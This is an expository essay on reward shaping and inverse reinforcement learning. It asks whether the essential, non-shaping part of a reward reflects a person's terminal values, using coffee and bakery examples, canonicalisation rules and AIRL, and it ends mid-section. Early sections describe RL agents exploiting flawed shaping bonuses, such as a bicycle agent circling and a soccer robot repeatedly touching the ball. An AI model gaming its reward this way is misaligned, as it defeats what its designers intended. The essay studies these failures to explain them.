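# Whether the non-shaping part of a reward corresponds to terminal human values

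## The assumption and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a series of decisions from numbers that score what it does. The agent is usually a program, though researchers also describe animals and people this way. The rule that supplies the numbers is the reward function. Part of a reward function may only guide the agent, so that removing it would not change the best course of action. Researchers call this part shaping, and the remainder is the essential part. This division suggests a way to learn what people value. Perhaps the essential part of a person's reward function rewards what the person wants for its own sake, while shaping rewards the means to it. The idea draws on a theorem, but the theorem does not prove it.

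### Reward and value

A woman in bed wants a cup of coffee. She has to walk to the kitchen, brew a pot and drink. The theory treats her morning as a sequence of states: in bed, in the kitchen, in the kitchen with a full pot, coffee drunk. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Suppose drinking has a reward of 10 and every other step has a reward of 0. Her return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. To discount a reward, we multiply it by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and drinking is the third step, which is delayed by two steps, her return from bed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

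A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because brewing can fail, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards.

The value function gives the expected return from a state onward. If the woman acts well, the value is 8.1 in bed, 9 in the kitchen and 10 beside the full pot. Standing in the kitchen has a high value but no reward. Its value comes from the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each state. If the power goes out and she has no other way to brew coffee, the kitchen's value drops to 0, but the reward for drinking coffee is still 10.

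### Shaping and the bicycle

Rewards like hers come late, and an agent that begins by acting at random may never reach them. Animal trainers have the same problem. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog being taught to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A trainer can keep adjusting the scheme as the dog improves. It is less clear that anyone can do this for a program, and a fixed bonus for progress can go badly wrong.

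In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. Circling was a good policy under this reward function because the agent earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

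Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step toward the goal gives an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Parr describes a soccer robot with the same problem. Its designers reward it for getting the ball, and it learns to touch the ball over and over without trying to score.

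### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this defect. Choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, and call it the potential. Then add to the reward of each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, a the action and s′ the state after it. This is potential shaping. The theorem is that, whatever the dynamics, the optimal policies with the addition are exactly the optimal policies without it. In Klassen's row of states, a potential that rises by 3 with each state adds 3 for a step forward and takes 3 away for a step back. A round trip now loses 2, just as it did before anyone added a bonus.

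The proof that potential shaping is harmless takes one sum. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so that the sum folds up like a telescope. For a run of n steps with original return G, the return with shaping is

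G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The last term, −Φ(s₀), doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the agent's choices don't affect where it starts and every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the ranking, because those choices do affect where the run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states, where the run stops. Entering the first brings a reward of 0 and entering the second a reward of 100, but the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent does better by choosing the state with a reward of 0. The remedy is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state, a condition that Grześ finds missing from the 1999 treatment. The shaped return is then G − Φ(s₀),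 which preserves the original ranking of policies. In tasks that never end, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs*, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

The coffee example shows how different a reward can look after this operation. Suppose the potential is 0 in bed, 5 in the kitchen, 8 when the pot is full, and 0 at the end, when the coffee has been drunk. The shaping rewards for the three steps are 4.5, 2.2 and −8, and with discounting they sum to zero. Adding them to the original rewards of 0, 0 and 10 gives 4.5 for walking to the kitchen, 2.2 for brewing and 2 for drinking. The return from bed is still 8.1. Going back to bed from the kitchen has a shaping reward of −5, so the woman gains nothing by pacing between the two. But anyone who read the new numbers as a list of what she cares about would conclude that she cares most about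 getting to the kitchen, even though the original rewards were only for drinking the coffee.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to a reward other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may produce worse policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when certain transitions are known to be impossible, provided that the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches. Another kind of bonus might be harmless in one particular environment, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless in others.

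### Ends and means

Philosophers also distinguish between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it instrumentally, because it leads to something else one values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) discusses a proposal to separate two ideas in that description. On this proposal, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end rather than for the sake of something else. Final value is the relevant idea for learning what people want, and writing on AI usually calls it terminal value.

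Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the contrast precise with a small model of a decision. A man can give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. He assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and he believes she will live with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The utilities express his terminal values and apply only to outcomes. He values penicillin only because he believes it makes her more likely to live. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would want to keep it away from her, but his utilities would stay the same.

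The distinction between terminal and instrumental value resembles the one between reward and the value function. The LessWrong entry *terminal vs instrumental* describes terminal value as usually local, meaning that it can be assessed at a single event, and instrumental value as dependent on the event's real or expected future. Reward likewise belongs to a single step, whereas the value function depends on everything that may follow. Power cuts can change the value function in the kitchen example without changing the reward, just as a change of belief can change the instrumental value of penicillin without changing terminal values. The match is not exact because a value function depends on the true dynamics, while a person's instrumental values depend on their beliefs about the dynamics, which may be false.

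### The assumption in two steps

With these terms in place, the assumption comes apart into two claims:

1. One can divide a person's reward function into an essential part and potential shaping.
2. The essential part is what the person ultimately values, and the shaping reflects what the person values as a means.

The first claim is mathematical, and it holds once someone has stated a rule for how much shaping to remove. The second is philosophical, and the theorem does not support it, because Ng and colleagues claim only that optimal behaviour is preserved. Their result concerns which policies are best and does not cover what anybody wants.

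A second potential for the coffee example shows how different two reward functions with the same best policy can be. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a suggestion by Ng and colleagues that the optimal value function would itself make a useful potential, though using it requires already having the solution. In the coffee example, this potential is 8.1 for the bed, 9 for the kitchen, 10 for the full pot and 0 for the end. Walking, brewing and drinking now all score exactly 0, and lying in bed for another step scores −0.81. The new reward function no longer rewards coffee and only penalizes departures from the plan. Since the woman's best policy is unchanged, the theorem gives no basis for identifying either reward function as hers.

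The word "shaping" is also ambiguous. Designers use it for any reward meant as guidance, but the theorem covers only rewards of one algebraic form. The bicycle bonus was meant as guidance but lacked that form, so no choice of Φ would remove it completely. Removing potential shaping would leave some of the bonus in the essential part, and under the second claim, that remainder would count as one of the designers' ends.

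The second claim still appeals to people who want to learn human values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) lists three reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour: the agent may have to outperform humans, work in new environments or be interpretable. All three favour a reward that leaves out means to other ends. For example, a machine that had learned to value coffee could go to a café during a power cut, when one that had learned to value kitchens would be of little help.

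A calculation that separated terminal from instrumental values would be very useful, because asking people directly works poorly. Yudkowsky thinks that the brain barely distinguishes the two, and that sorting them takes "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". For example, someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime may need a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness.

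Perhaps the best mathematical argument for the assumption comes from *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives potential shaping makes the same updates throughout as an agent that receives none but starts with the potential built into its value estimates. Shaping of this kind works like advice about where things lead, and such advice is much of what separates a means from an end. The result does not provide a way to recover that advice from a finished reward function.

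Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, come close to making the assumption in practice. They turn a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one and display it so that people can check it against what users intended. They found that the simplified versions were often much easier to understand, but it would take a further argument to show that the easiest of several equivalent rewards to understand is also the one that lists a person's terminal values.

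### Three things called a human's reward

"A person's reward function" can mean a reward that a designer writes, one that an algorithm learns from the person's choices, or one that the person's brain computes. The assumption may hold for some of these but not others.

Asking a designer what a reward is for is more reliable than inferring its purpose from the written function. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reports on a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, 13 of which include shaping. Of the eight that the reviewers characterised in full, none explicitly separated its shaping from its true reward or used a recognised safe method. In seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, a drive that crashes halfway earned more than staying parked, though presumably nobody prefers the crash. In a survey that Knox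 cites, 92% of 24 experts designed their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the resulting behaviour looked right. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adds that shaping terms tend to encode people's ideas of how to do a task instead of the outcome they intend. For this kind of reward, it may be sensible to follow Knox's recommendation to write down the unshaped reward first and keep any shaping separate from it.

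A learned reward has no author who can explain it. The learner observes a person's behaviour and has to infer both the person's reward and their planner, the process that turns reward into action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both. A woman who loves coffee and plans well acts just like one who hates it and plans to minimise her reward, and any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Algorithms therefore add assumptions about how people choose, and a wrong assumption can lead the learner to treat a means as an end, the mistake that gives *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) its title. Much of this does little harm when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*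 (2022) gives as the main use of a learned reward. Any two rewards that differ only by potential shaping serve that purpose equally well, but they are not interchangeable for someone trying to identify a person's ends.

A brain also computes a reward, one that no person wrote and no algorithm estimated. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat an animal's primary reward function as a product of evolution, and count such a function as good if it leads to evolutionary success across environments. On this view, hunger and curiosity seem to guide the animal towards reproduction, so they might count as shaping. But a person who has them may care about food and discovery for their own sake and not about reproduction at all, so a signal that is a means to reproduction in evolutionary terms can be an end for the person.

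## How a reward is divided, and why the result depends on the rule

We can remove the shaping from a reward only if we know which part is shaping, whether the reward comes from a designer, an algorithm or a brain. We cannot identify that part from the reward values alone. If adding the shaping from a potential Φ turns one reward into a second, adding the shaping from −Φ turns the second back into the first, so either could be the original and the other its shaped version.

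Shaping therefore sorts rewards into equivalence classes, each containing a reward and everything that shaping can turn it into. To get an essential part, we need a rule that picks one member of each class. The difference between that member and the original reward then counts as the shaping. Researchers have proposed several mathematically sound rules, but they pick different members of the same class.

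### The bakery

We can compare the rules using a small example. A person at home can walk to the bakery and eat there, for a reward of 1, or stay at home, for a reward of 0. From the bakery they can only walk home, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. We can write any reward in this example as (x, y, z), where x is the reward for going to the bakery and eating, y for returning home, and z for staying at home. The original reward is (1, 0, 0), which represents a liking only for bread.

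Let the potential be h at home and b at the bakery. Shaping turns the three numbers into

x + 0.9b − h,  y + 0.9h − b,  z − 0.1h.

Since h and b can be anything, we can move two of the three numbers wherever we like. One combination never moves:

k = x + 0.9y − 1.9z.

Adding up the changes confirms this. Eating contributes 0.9b − h, returning contributes 0.9 times (0.9h − b), and staying contributes −1.9 times −0.1h. The b terms cancel, leaving −h + 0.81h + 0.19h, which is zero.

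The number k is also how much more a person earns from a trip to the bakery and back than from staying at home for the same two steps. The trip earns x + 0.9y, staying earns z + 0.9z, or 1.9z, and both end at home. A person who goes out again and again has a return of (x + 0.9y)/0.19, and one who stays in forever has a return of z/0.1. The first is larger, and so going out is best, exactly when k is positive. Jenner and colleagues define a quantity of this kind for any two two-step routes with the same start and end. They call it the curl, after the similar quantity in vector calculus, and prove that it is zero for any reward that is pure shaping.

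The original reward has k = 1, so its class consists of all triples with k = 1. One of them is (2, 1, 1), in which the person likes everything but likes bread most. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses larger classes, because it also treats two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other, up to shaping. Every reward for the bakery then falls into one of three classes, depending on whether k is positive, zero or negative. The rules below keep the scale fixed.

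*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller case. An agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same state. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so only the difference between them affects the choice. One rule sets the second reward to zero and gives the whole difference to the first. Another gives half the difference to the first action and minus half to the second. Liu and colleagues call the chosen member of a class the "core" reward. They wanted policies that do well even under the worst of many possible rewards, and they proved that replacing every reward with its core leaves each policy's worst case unchanged. Either rule works for that purpose, but the choice matters if the core is read as a list of a person's likes and dislikes, because the person would seem neutral about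 the second action under the first rule and seem to dislike it under the second.

The same problem arises when algorithms infer a reward from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that all members of a shaping class fit the observed behaviour equally well, and adds a normalisation that selects one of them. The rewards such algorithms infer therefore depend on both the person and the normalisation.

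### The smallest member

Jenner and colleagues base their rule on divergence, another idea from vector calculus. The divergence of a reward R at a state s is

div R(s) = (1/ν(s)) × [Σ w·R over steps out of s − γ × Σ w·R over steps into s],

where w is a positive weight for each possible step and ν a positive weight for each state. It measures the reward on the way out of a state minus the discounted reward on the way in. Jenner and colleagues proved that every reward is the sum of a reward with zero divergence everywhere and some potential shaping, and that there is only one way to split it like this. The zero-divergence part is also the smallest member of the class, if we measure size by squaring the reward of each step, multiplying by the step's weight and adding up.

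In the bakery with equal weights, zero divergence requires y = 0.9x at the bakery and x + z = 0.9(y + z) at home. With k = 1, (x, y, z) is about (0.18, 0.17, −0.35). Nobody added any shaping to the original reward, but this rule counts 0.82 of the 1 point for eating bread as shaping. The remainder slightly rewards eating, rewards the walk home almost equally, and penalizes staying in more strongly.

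The result changes with the weights. If staying at home counts ten times as much as the other steps, the result is (0.46, 0.41, −0.09), and the aversion to staying at home almost disappears. In general, the three numbers are proportional to 1/w for eating, 0.9/w for returning and −1.9/w for staying, where w is the weight of that step. None of these can be zero, so no choice of weights recovers (1, 0, 0). Very large weights on returning and staying come close, but to choose them we would already have to know that (1, 0, 0) is the answer.

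Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Equal weights seem natural for a finite list of steps, but Jenner and colleagues point out that in a continuous world, "equal" depends on how one measures states and actions. They compare picking a member of the class to fixing a gauge in physics, where a physicist settles on one of several formulas that describe the same motion. Their rule has practical merits, though these have no bearing on what a person wants. It uses only steps that can actually happen, and removing the shaping never moves two rewards further apart.

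### Sparse and smooth members

Jenner and Gleave, whose aim was to make learned rewards readable, choose the member of the class with the lowest cost J. They offer two kinds of cost. The first favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most steps:

J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s′))].

The second favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))].

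Here E is an average over a chosen distribution of steps, or of consecutive pairs of steps, and f(u) is either the absolute value |u| or log(1 + |u|).

With equal weights and absolute values, the sparsest reward for the bakery is the one with the lowest |x| + |y| + |z| among those with k = 1. The sum is smallest when only staying has a nonzero reward, because its multiplier in k, −1.9, is the largest in absolute value. The result is (0, 0, −0.53), since −1.9 × −0.53 is about 1. Its absolute values sum to 0.53, against 1 for the original, and the logarithmic version gives the same reward. This reward describes a person who dislikes staying at home but has no liking for bread and does not care what happens elsewhere.

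The smoothness cost does not determine a single reward. If every possible pair of consecutive steps counts equally, the smoothest members are all those in which eating and returning have the same reward and staying has 0.53 less. Both (0, 0, −0.53) and (0.53, 0.53, 0) qualify, so the person might hate being in or enjoy being out. Adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping that leaves the differences between steps unchanged, so this rule needs a second one to fix the constant.

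### Averages and baselines

Gleave and colleagues wanted to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one without training an agent on either. They first convert each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every member of a shaping class:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are independent random draws from a chosen distribution of states, and A is a random draw from a chosen distribution of actions. The second term inside the brackets subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward of this step and that average by the same amount, so the change cancels. The first term cancels changes in the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

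The formula draws S and S′ independently, so it needs a reward for every pair of states, including going from the bakery to the bakery, which nobody in the example can do. Suppose rewards depend only on where a step starts and ends, and the formula draws home and bakery equally often. If we give the impossible step a reward of 0, the canonical form of (1, 0, 0) is (0.275, 0.225, −0.275). If we give it a reward of 1, the canonical form is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Changing the reward for a step that never happens therefore changes the value of the walk home from positive to negative, from something the person likes to something they dislike.

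Gleave and colleagues included impossible steps on purpose, since a step that is impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the formula then uses a learned reward on steps unlike any it was trained on, where its values are inaccurate. The result also depends on the choice of distribution. If the formula draws home nine times out of ten and the impossible step has a reward of 0, the canonical form is (0.82, 0.01, −0.09), which is close to the original.

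A rule from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, shows more clearly where such differences come from. Choose any policy π as a reference and compute its value function V. The chosen member of the class is then

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′),

averaged over the possible next states. In the bakery every step has a certain outcome, so there is nothing to average. If the reference policy is to stay at home whenever possible, V is zero in both states and the rule gives (1, 0, 0). If the reference policy is always to go out, V is 5.26 at home and 4.74 at the bakery, and the rule gives (0, 0, −0.53). The rule subtracts whatever the reference policy earns, so the chosen way of life becomes the zero point and the reward describes departures from it. Measured against a life at home, the person likes bread. Measured against a life of going out, they dislike staying in.

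Every reward in the following table has k = 1. The last column interprets the numbers as a list of ends, following the assumption.

| Rule | Eat | Return | Stay | Apparent ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | Likes bread |
| Zero divergence, equal weights | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.35 | Mostly dislikes staying in |
| Zero divergence, staying weighted tenfold | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.09 | Likes bread and the walk home |
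| Lowest sum of absolute values | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | Dislikes staying in |
| Gleave and colleagues, impossible step 0 | 0.275 | 0.225 | −0.275 | Some of everything |
| Gleave and colleagues, impossible step 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Likes bread, dislikes all else |
| Skalse and colleagues, random reference policy | 0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | Likes bread, dislikes staying in |

The choice of rule matters little for comparing rewards, which was the purpose Skalse and colleagues had in mind. A rule for comparing rewards has to treat all members of a class alike, but it does not have to pick the right one. Skalse and colleagues proved that every distance they build in this way, whatever the reference policy, gives both an upper and a lower bound on how much an agent can lose by pursuing one reward instead of another. Any two such distances agree up to constant factors.

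### The optimal advantage function

The reward (0, 0, −0.53) has come up twice, as the sparsest member and as the result of using the best policy as a reference. It is a well-known object in its own right. The optimal advantage function states how much worse each action is than the best one available:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

V* is the optimal value function, and Q* is the return from taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards. An action's advantage is Q* − V*. In the bakery example, V* is 5.26 at home. Staying in once and then going out as usual returns 0.9 × 5.26, or 4.74, so the advantage of staying in is −0.53. Eating and returning are the best available actions in their states, so their advantage is 0.

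This holds beyond the bakery. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every class has exactly one member in which the best action in each state has a reward of 0, and that this member is the optimal advantage function. There can be only one in the bakery because, if shaping leaves both eating and returning at 0, then h = 0.9b and b = 0.9h, so h = 0.81h and both potentials must be zero. Any reward therefore splits into its optimal advantage function and the shaping from its optimal value function.

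This rule for finding the essential part needs no weights, made-up steps or arbitrary reference policy, and it gives a unique answer. But, as in the coffee example, it leaves only penalties in the essential part, and whatever the person enjoys goes into the shaping part.

Researchers value this member because it makes planning easy. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) notes that a decision problem in this form is trivial to solve, since an agent only has to pick an action with a reward of 0 in every state. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call the same function "highly shaped" when an agent uses it as a reward, because the immediate reward already contains everything the agent needs to act well. In the bakery, then, the sparsity rule removes the shaping and leaves a reward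 that Knox and colleagues would call highly shaped. Both descriptions are correct relative to a starting reward, but the class doesn't specify which reward to start from.

The sparsest member does not always match the optimal advantage function. If the sparsity penalty counts staying at home twice, the penalty is 1.05 for (0, 0, −0.53) and 1 for (1, 0, 0), so the rule again selects the reward for bread.

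### What the class fixes

In the bakery, the class determines only k. In general, it determines how much better or worse any policy is than another that starts from the same place. It also determines the advantage of every action under every policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to characterise pure shaping rewards as exactly those under which no action has an advantage over another, whatever policy the agent follows.

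Watching people more closely does not solve this problem. Suppose that the person sometimes stays in by mistake, and that larger losses make mistakes rarer. We could then learn something about the size of the loss from how often the person stays in, which we could not do with a perfect planner. But Boltzmann rationality, the model of such behaviour that researchers use most, depends on the reward only through the optimal advantage function. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that function determines the reward only up to shaping and a second change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering their average. We can therefore learn about k from the person's mistakes, but not about bread.

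The rule determines everything else, including which step gets the credit, where the zero point lies in each state, and whether the person likes anything at all. These seem to be the things we would want to know about someone's ends. For example, two neighbours might walk to the bakery together every morning, one because he loves bread and the other because he cannot bear to be at home. The first has no feelings about being at home, and the second has none about bread. These two have different terminal values if any two people do.

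A new option might make the neighbours behave differently. Suppose a park opens, and walking there and back has a reward of 0 for both. The bread lover still goes to the bakery, while the restless neighbour is now just as happy to go to the park. But this test depends on neither of them having feelings about the park. If the restless neighbour dislikes the walk there by 1 point, the two rewards again differ only by potential shaping, and the neighbours go on behaving alike.

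### Simplicity as evidence about ends

The park example suggests a defence of the assumption. With the park added, the restless neighbour needs two dislikes, one of staying in and one of walking to the park, to imitate the bread lover, whose behaviour can be explained by a single liking for bread. Perhaps people have few ends and many means, in which case the simplest reward in a class is probably the one that lists the ends. Shaping does tend to make rewards more complicated. For example, a potential of 2 at home and 3 at the bakery turns (1, 0, 0) into (1.7, −1.2, −0.2), and someone who saw only the second reward could reasonably suspect that it came from a simpler one.

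Jenner and Gleave suggest finding the best member under several cost functions and showing the user all of them, since a reward can be easy to read for different reasons. The reply's claim that simplicity is evidence about the person is stronger, and the bakery example gives it mixed support.

Before the park opens, simplicity does not favour the reward for eating bread. Three members tie with one non-zero step each, namely 1 for eating, 1.11 for walking home, and −0.53 for staying in. Choosing the smallest sum of absolute values breaks the tie, but it picks the wrong member, the penalty for staying in. The same happens in the coffee example from the previous section. If the possible steps are walking, brewing, drinking and lying in bed, the reward for drinking has a sum of 10 and the equivalent penalty for lying in bed has a sum of 0.81, so the rule picks the penalty.

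Once the model includes the park, with a reward of 0 for going there and back, (1, 0, 0) has the lowest sum, and the rule recovers the liking for bread. This supports the reply. Each option the person turns down rules out some rival explanations, so simplicity may work better in an environment with many options than in one with few. It also means that our conclusion about the person's ends depends on whether the model includes a park the person never visits.

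The rule fails again, with or without the park, if the story changes slightly so that the person buys bread at the bakery and eats it on coming home. The reward of 1 then belongs to the walk back. With the park in the model, the sparsest equivalent reward gives 0.9 for walking to the bakery and nothing for coming home with the bread, so a means is rewarded as if it were the end. This happens because, with discounting, a reward that comes one step sooner can be a tenth smaller and still give the same return. If an end always follows its means, the sum of absolute values is always lower when the reward goes to the means.

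The answer also depends on how finely we describe the world. In the version without the park, the person eats at the bakery. If there are two equally good routes to it and three equally dull ways to spend time at home, and we list each as a separate action, the sum counts eating twice and staying three times. The sum is then 2 for a liking for bread, 1.58 for a dislike of staying in, and 1.11 for a liking for the walk home. So the sparsest member now describes someone who goes out because they enjoy the walk home, although nothing about the person has changed.

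We also can't choose the simplest reward from all rewards instead of from one class, because the simplest is zero everywhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites earlier work showing that this reward is consistent with any behaviour unless we assume that the actions a person never takes are worse than the ones they do take. Scale causes a similar problem, because shrinking (1, 0, 0) to (0.01, 0, 0) makes the reward count as simpler without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave avoid this by not counting rescaled rewards as equivalent.

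A defender could answer that the relevant simplicity is that of human motives, and that "likes bread" is a simpler motive than "likes walking home from the bakery". Most of us would probably agree. But that judgment depends on what we already know about people and bread, and none of the rules above includes that knowledge.

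## Strategies that fit only one environment

A learner that knows nothing about people and bread has to rely on behaviour, and behaviour in one environment shows only which routine a person prefers there. To tell whether that routine is an end or a means, the learner has to find out what the person does when the environment changes.

### The park

The park example from the previous section shows how a wrong guess can do harm. Suppose a learner watches the bread lover before the park opens and settles on (0, 0, −0.53), the penalty for staying in, instead of the true reward, (1, 0, 0). When the park opens, the learner has no data about the walk there or the walk back, so it gives both a reward of 0, which happens to match the bread lover's true reward for them.

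Under the true reward, starting from home, repeatedly going to the bakery has a return of 5.26 and repeatedly going to the park has a return of 0. Under the learned reward, both routines return 0, so a machine that planned the person's outings would have no reason to choose the bakery over the park. If the walk to the park were worth even 0.01, the machine would choose the park every time, and the person would lose almost all of the 5.26.

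This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which requires shaping on every step, including the new ones. As with the restless neighbour, the learned reward would stay equivalent only if it included a 1-point penalty for a trip to the park, and nothing the person did before the park opened could have revealed that penalty.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows more generally that behaviour in an environment is compatible with any reward for a step that is impossible there. The paper also proves that whatever we compute from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. We therefore can't use any of the rules in the previous section to work out, from behaviour in a world without a park, whether the person would choose the park over the bakery.

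The same problem arises without new steps when existing actions start leading to different places. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a small example. An agent starts each trip by choosing action a, which leads to place A, or action b, which leads to place B. Returning from A gives a reward of 1, and returning from B gives −1. Without discounting, an equivalent reward gives 1 for action a, −1 for action b and 0 for the return. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the original reward switches to b. An agent with the equivalent reward keeps choosing a and loses 1 point of the original reward on every trip, because its reward still favors a, which was only worth choosing when it led to A.

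### Learning the reward and the shaping separately

Fu and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid this mistake. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, learns a reward from the behaviour of an expert, meaning whoever provides the demonstrations. It trains a classifier and a policy against each other. The classifier looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the expert and not from the policy:

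D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a score that the classifier learns. The policy receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). The first term rewards steps with high scores, and the second encourages the policy to vary its actions. Training alternates between the policy and the classifier until the policy behaves like the expert and the classifier does no better than chance.

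At that point D is 1/2 everywhere, so f equals log π(a|s). AIRL assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often but not always, which makes log π(a|s) a version of the advantage function, a measure of how good each action is compared with the expert's usual behavior. Without further restrictions, AIRL would learn this function as its reward. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward often just encourages an agent to mimic the expert, even after the environment has changed.

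To get at the reward itself, they gave the score a fixed form:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The first term, g, is meant to capture the reward, and the other two are potential shaping with h as the potential. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the score needs the shaping terms even if the true reward depends only on states, because it has to match an advantage that differs between actions.

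Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does g.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- Links connect all the states. Two states share a link if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.
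- Training reaches its exact optimum, where the policy matches the expert.

The proof is short. At the optimum, the score equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V the value function. Let e be the error in g and d the error in h. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

e(s) − d(s) + γd(s′) = 0

for every possible step. If a state s can lead to two different states, only d(s′) differs between the two equations, so d must be the same at both. The links spread this equality to all states, which makes d a constant c, and e is then (1 − γ)c.

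This is the best case for the assumption that the essential part of a reward represents a person's ends. The learned g represents what the expert wants, h represents how useful each state is for getting it, and the algorithm has separated the two using behaviour alone.

The two-place bakery world has deterministic dynamics, and its states are linked because home can lead to either home or the bakery. A reward that depends only on states must assign the same number to eating and to staying in, because both steps start at home. The only such reward in the class, up to a constant, assigns 1.11 to being at the bakery. That seems a sensible description of someone who loves bread, but AIRL would give the same answer for someone who enjoys the walk home and for someone who hates staying in, because all three behave alike. AIRL gets the bread lover roughly right because the first condition rules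 out the other two in advance.

### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where taking any action in one particular state gave a reward of 1. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, it was shaped.

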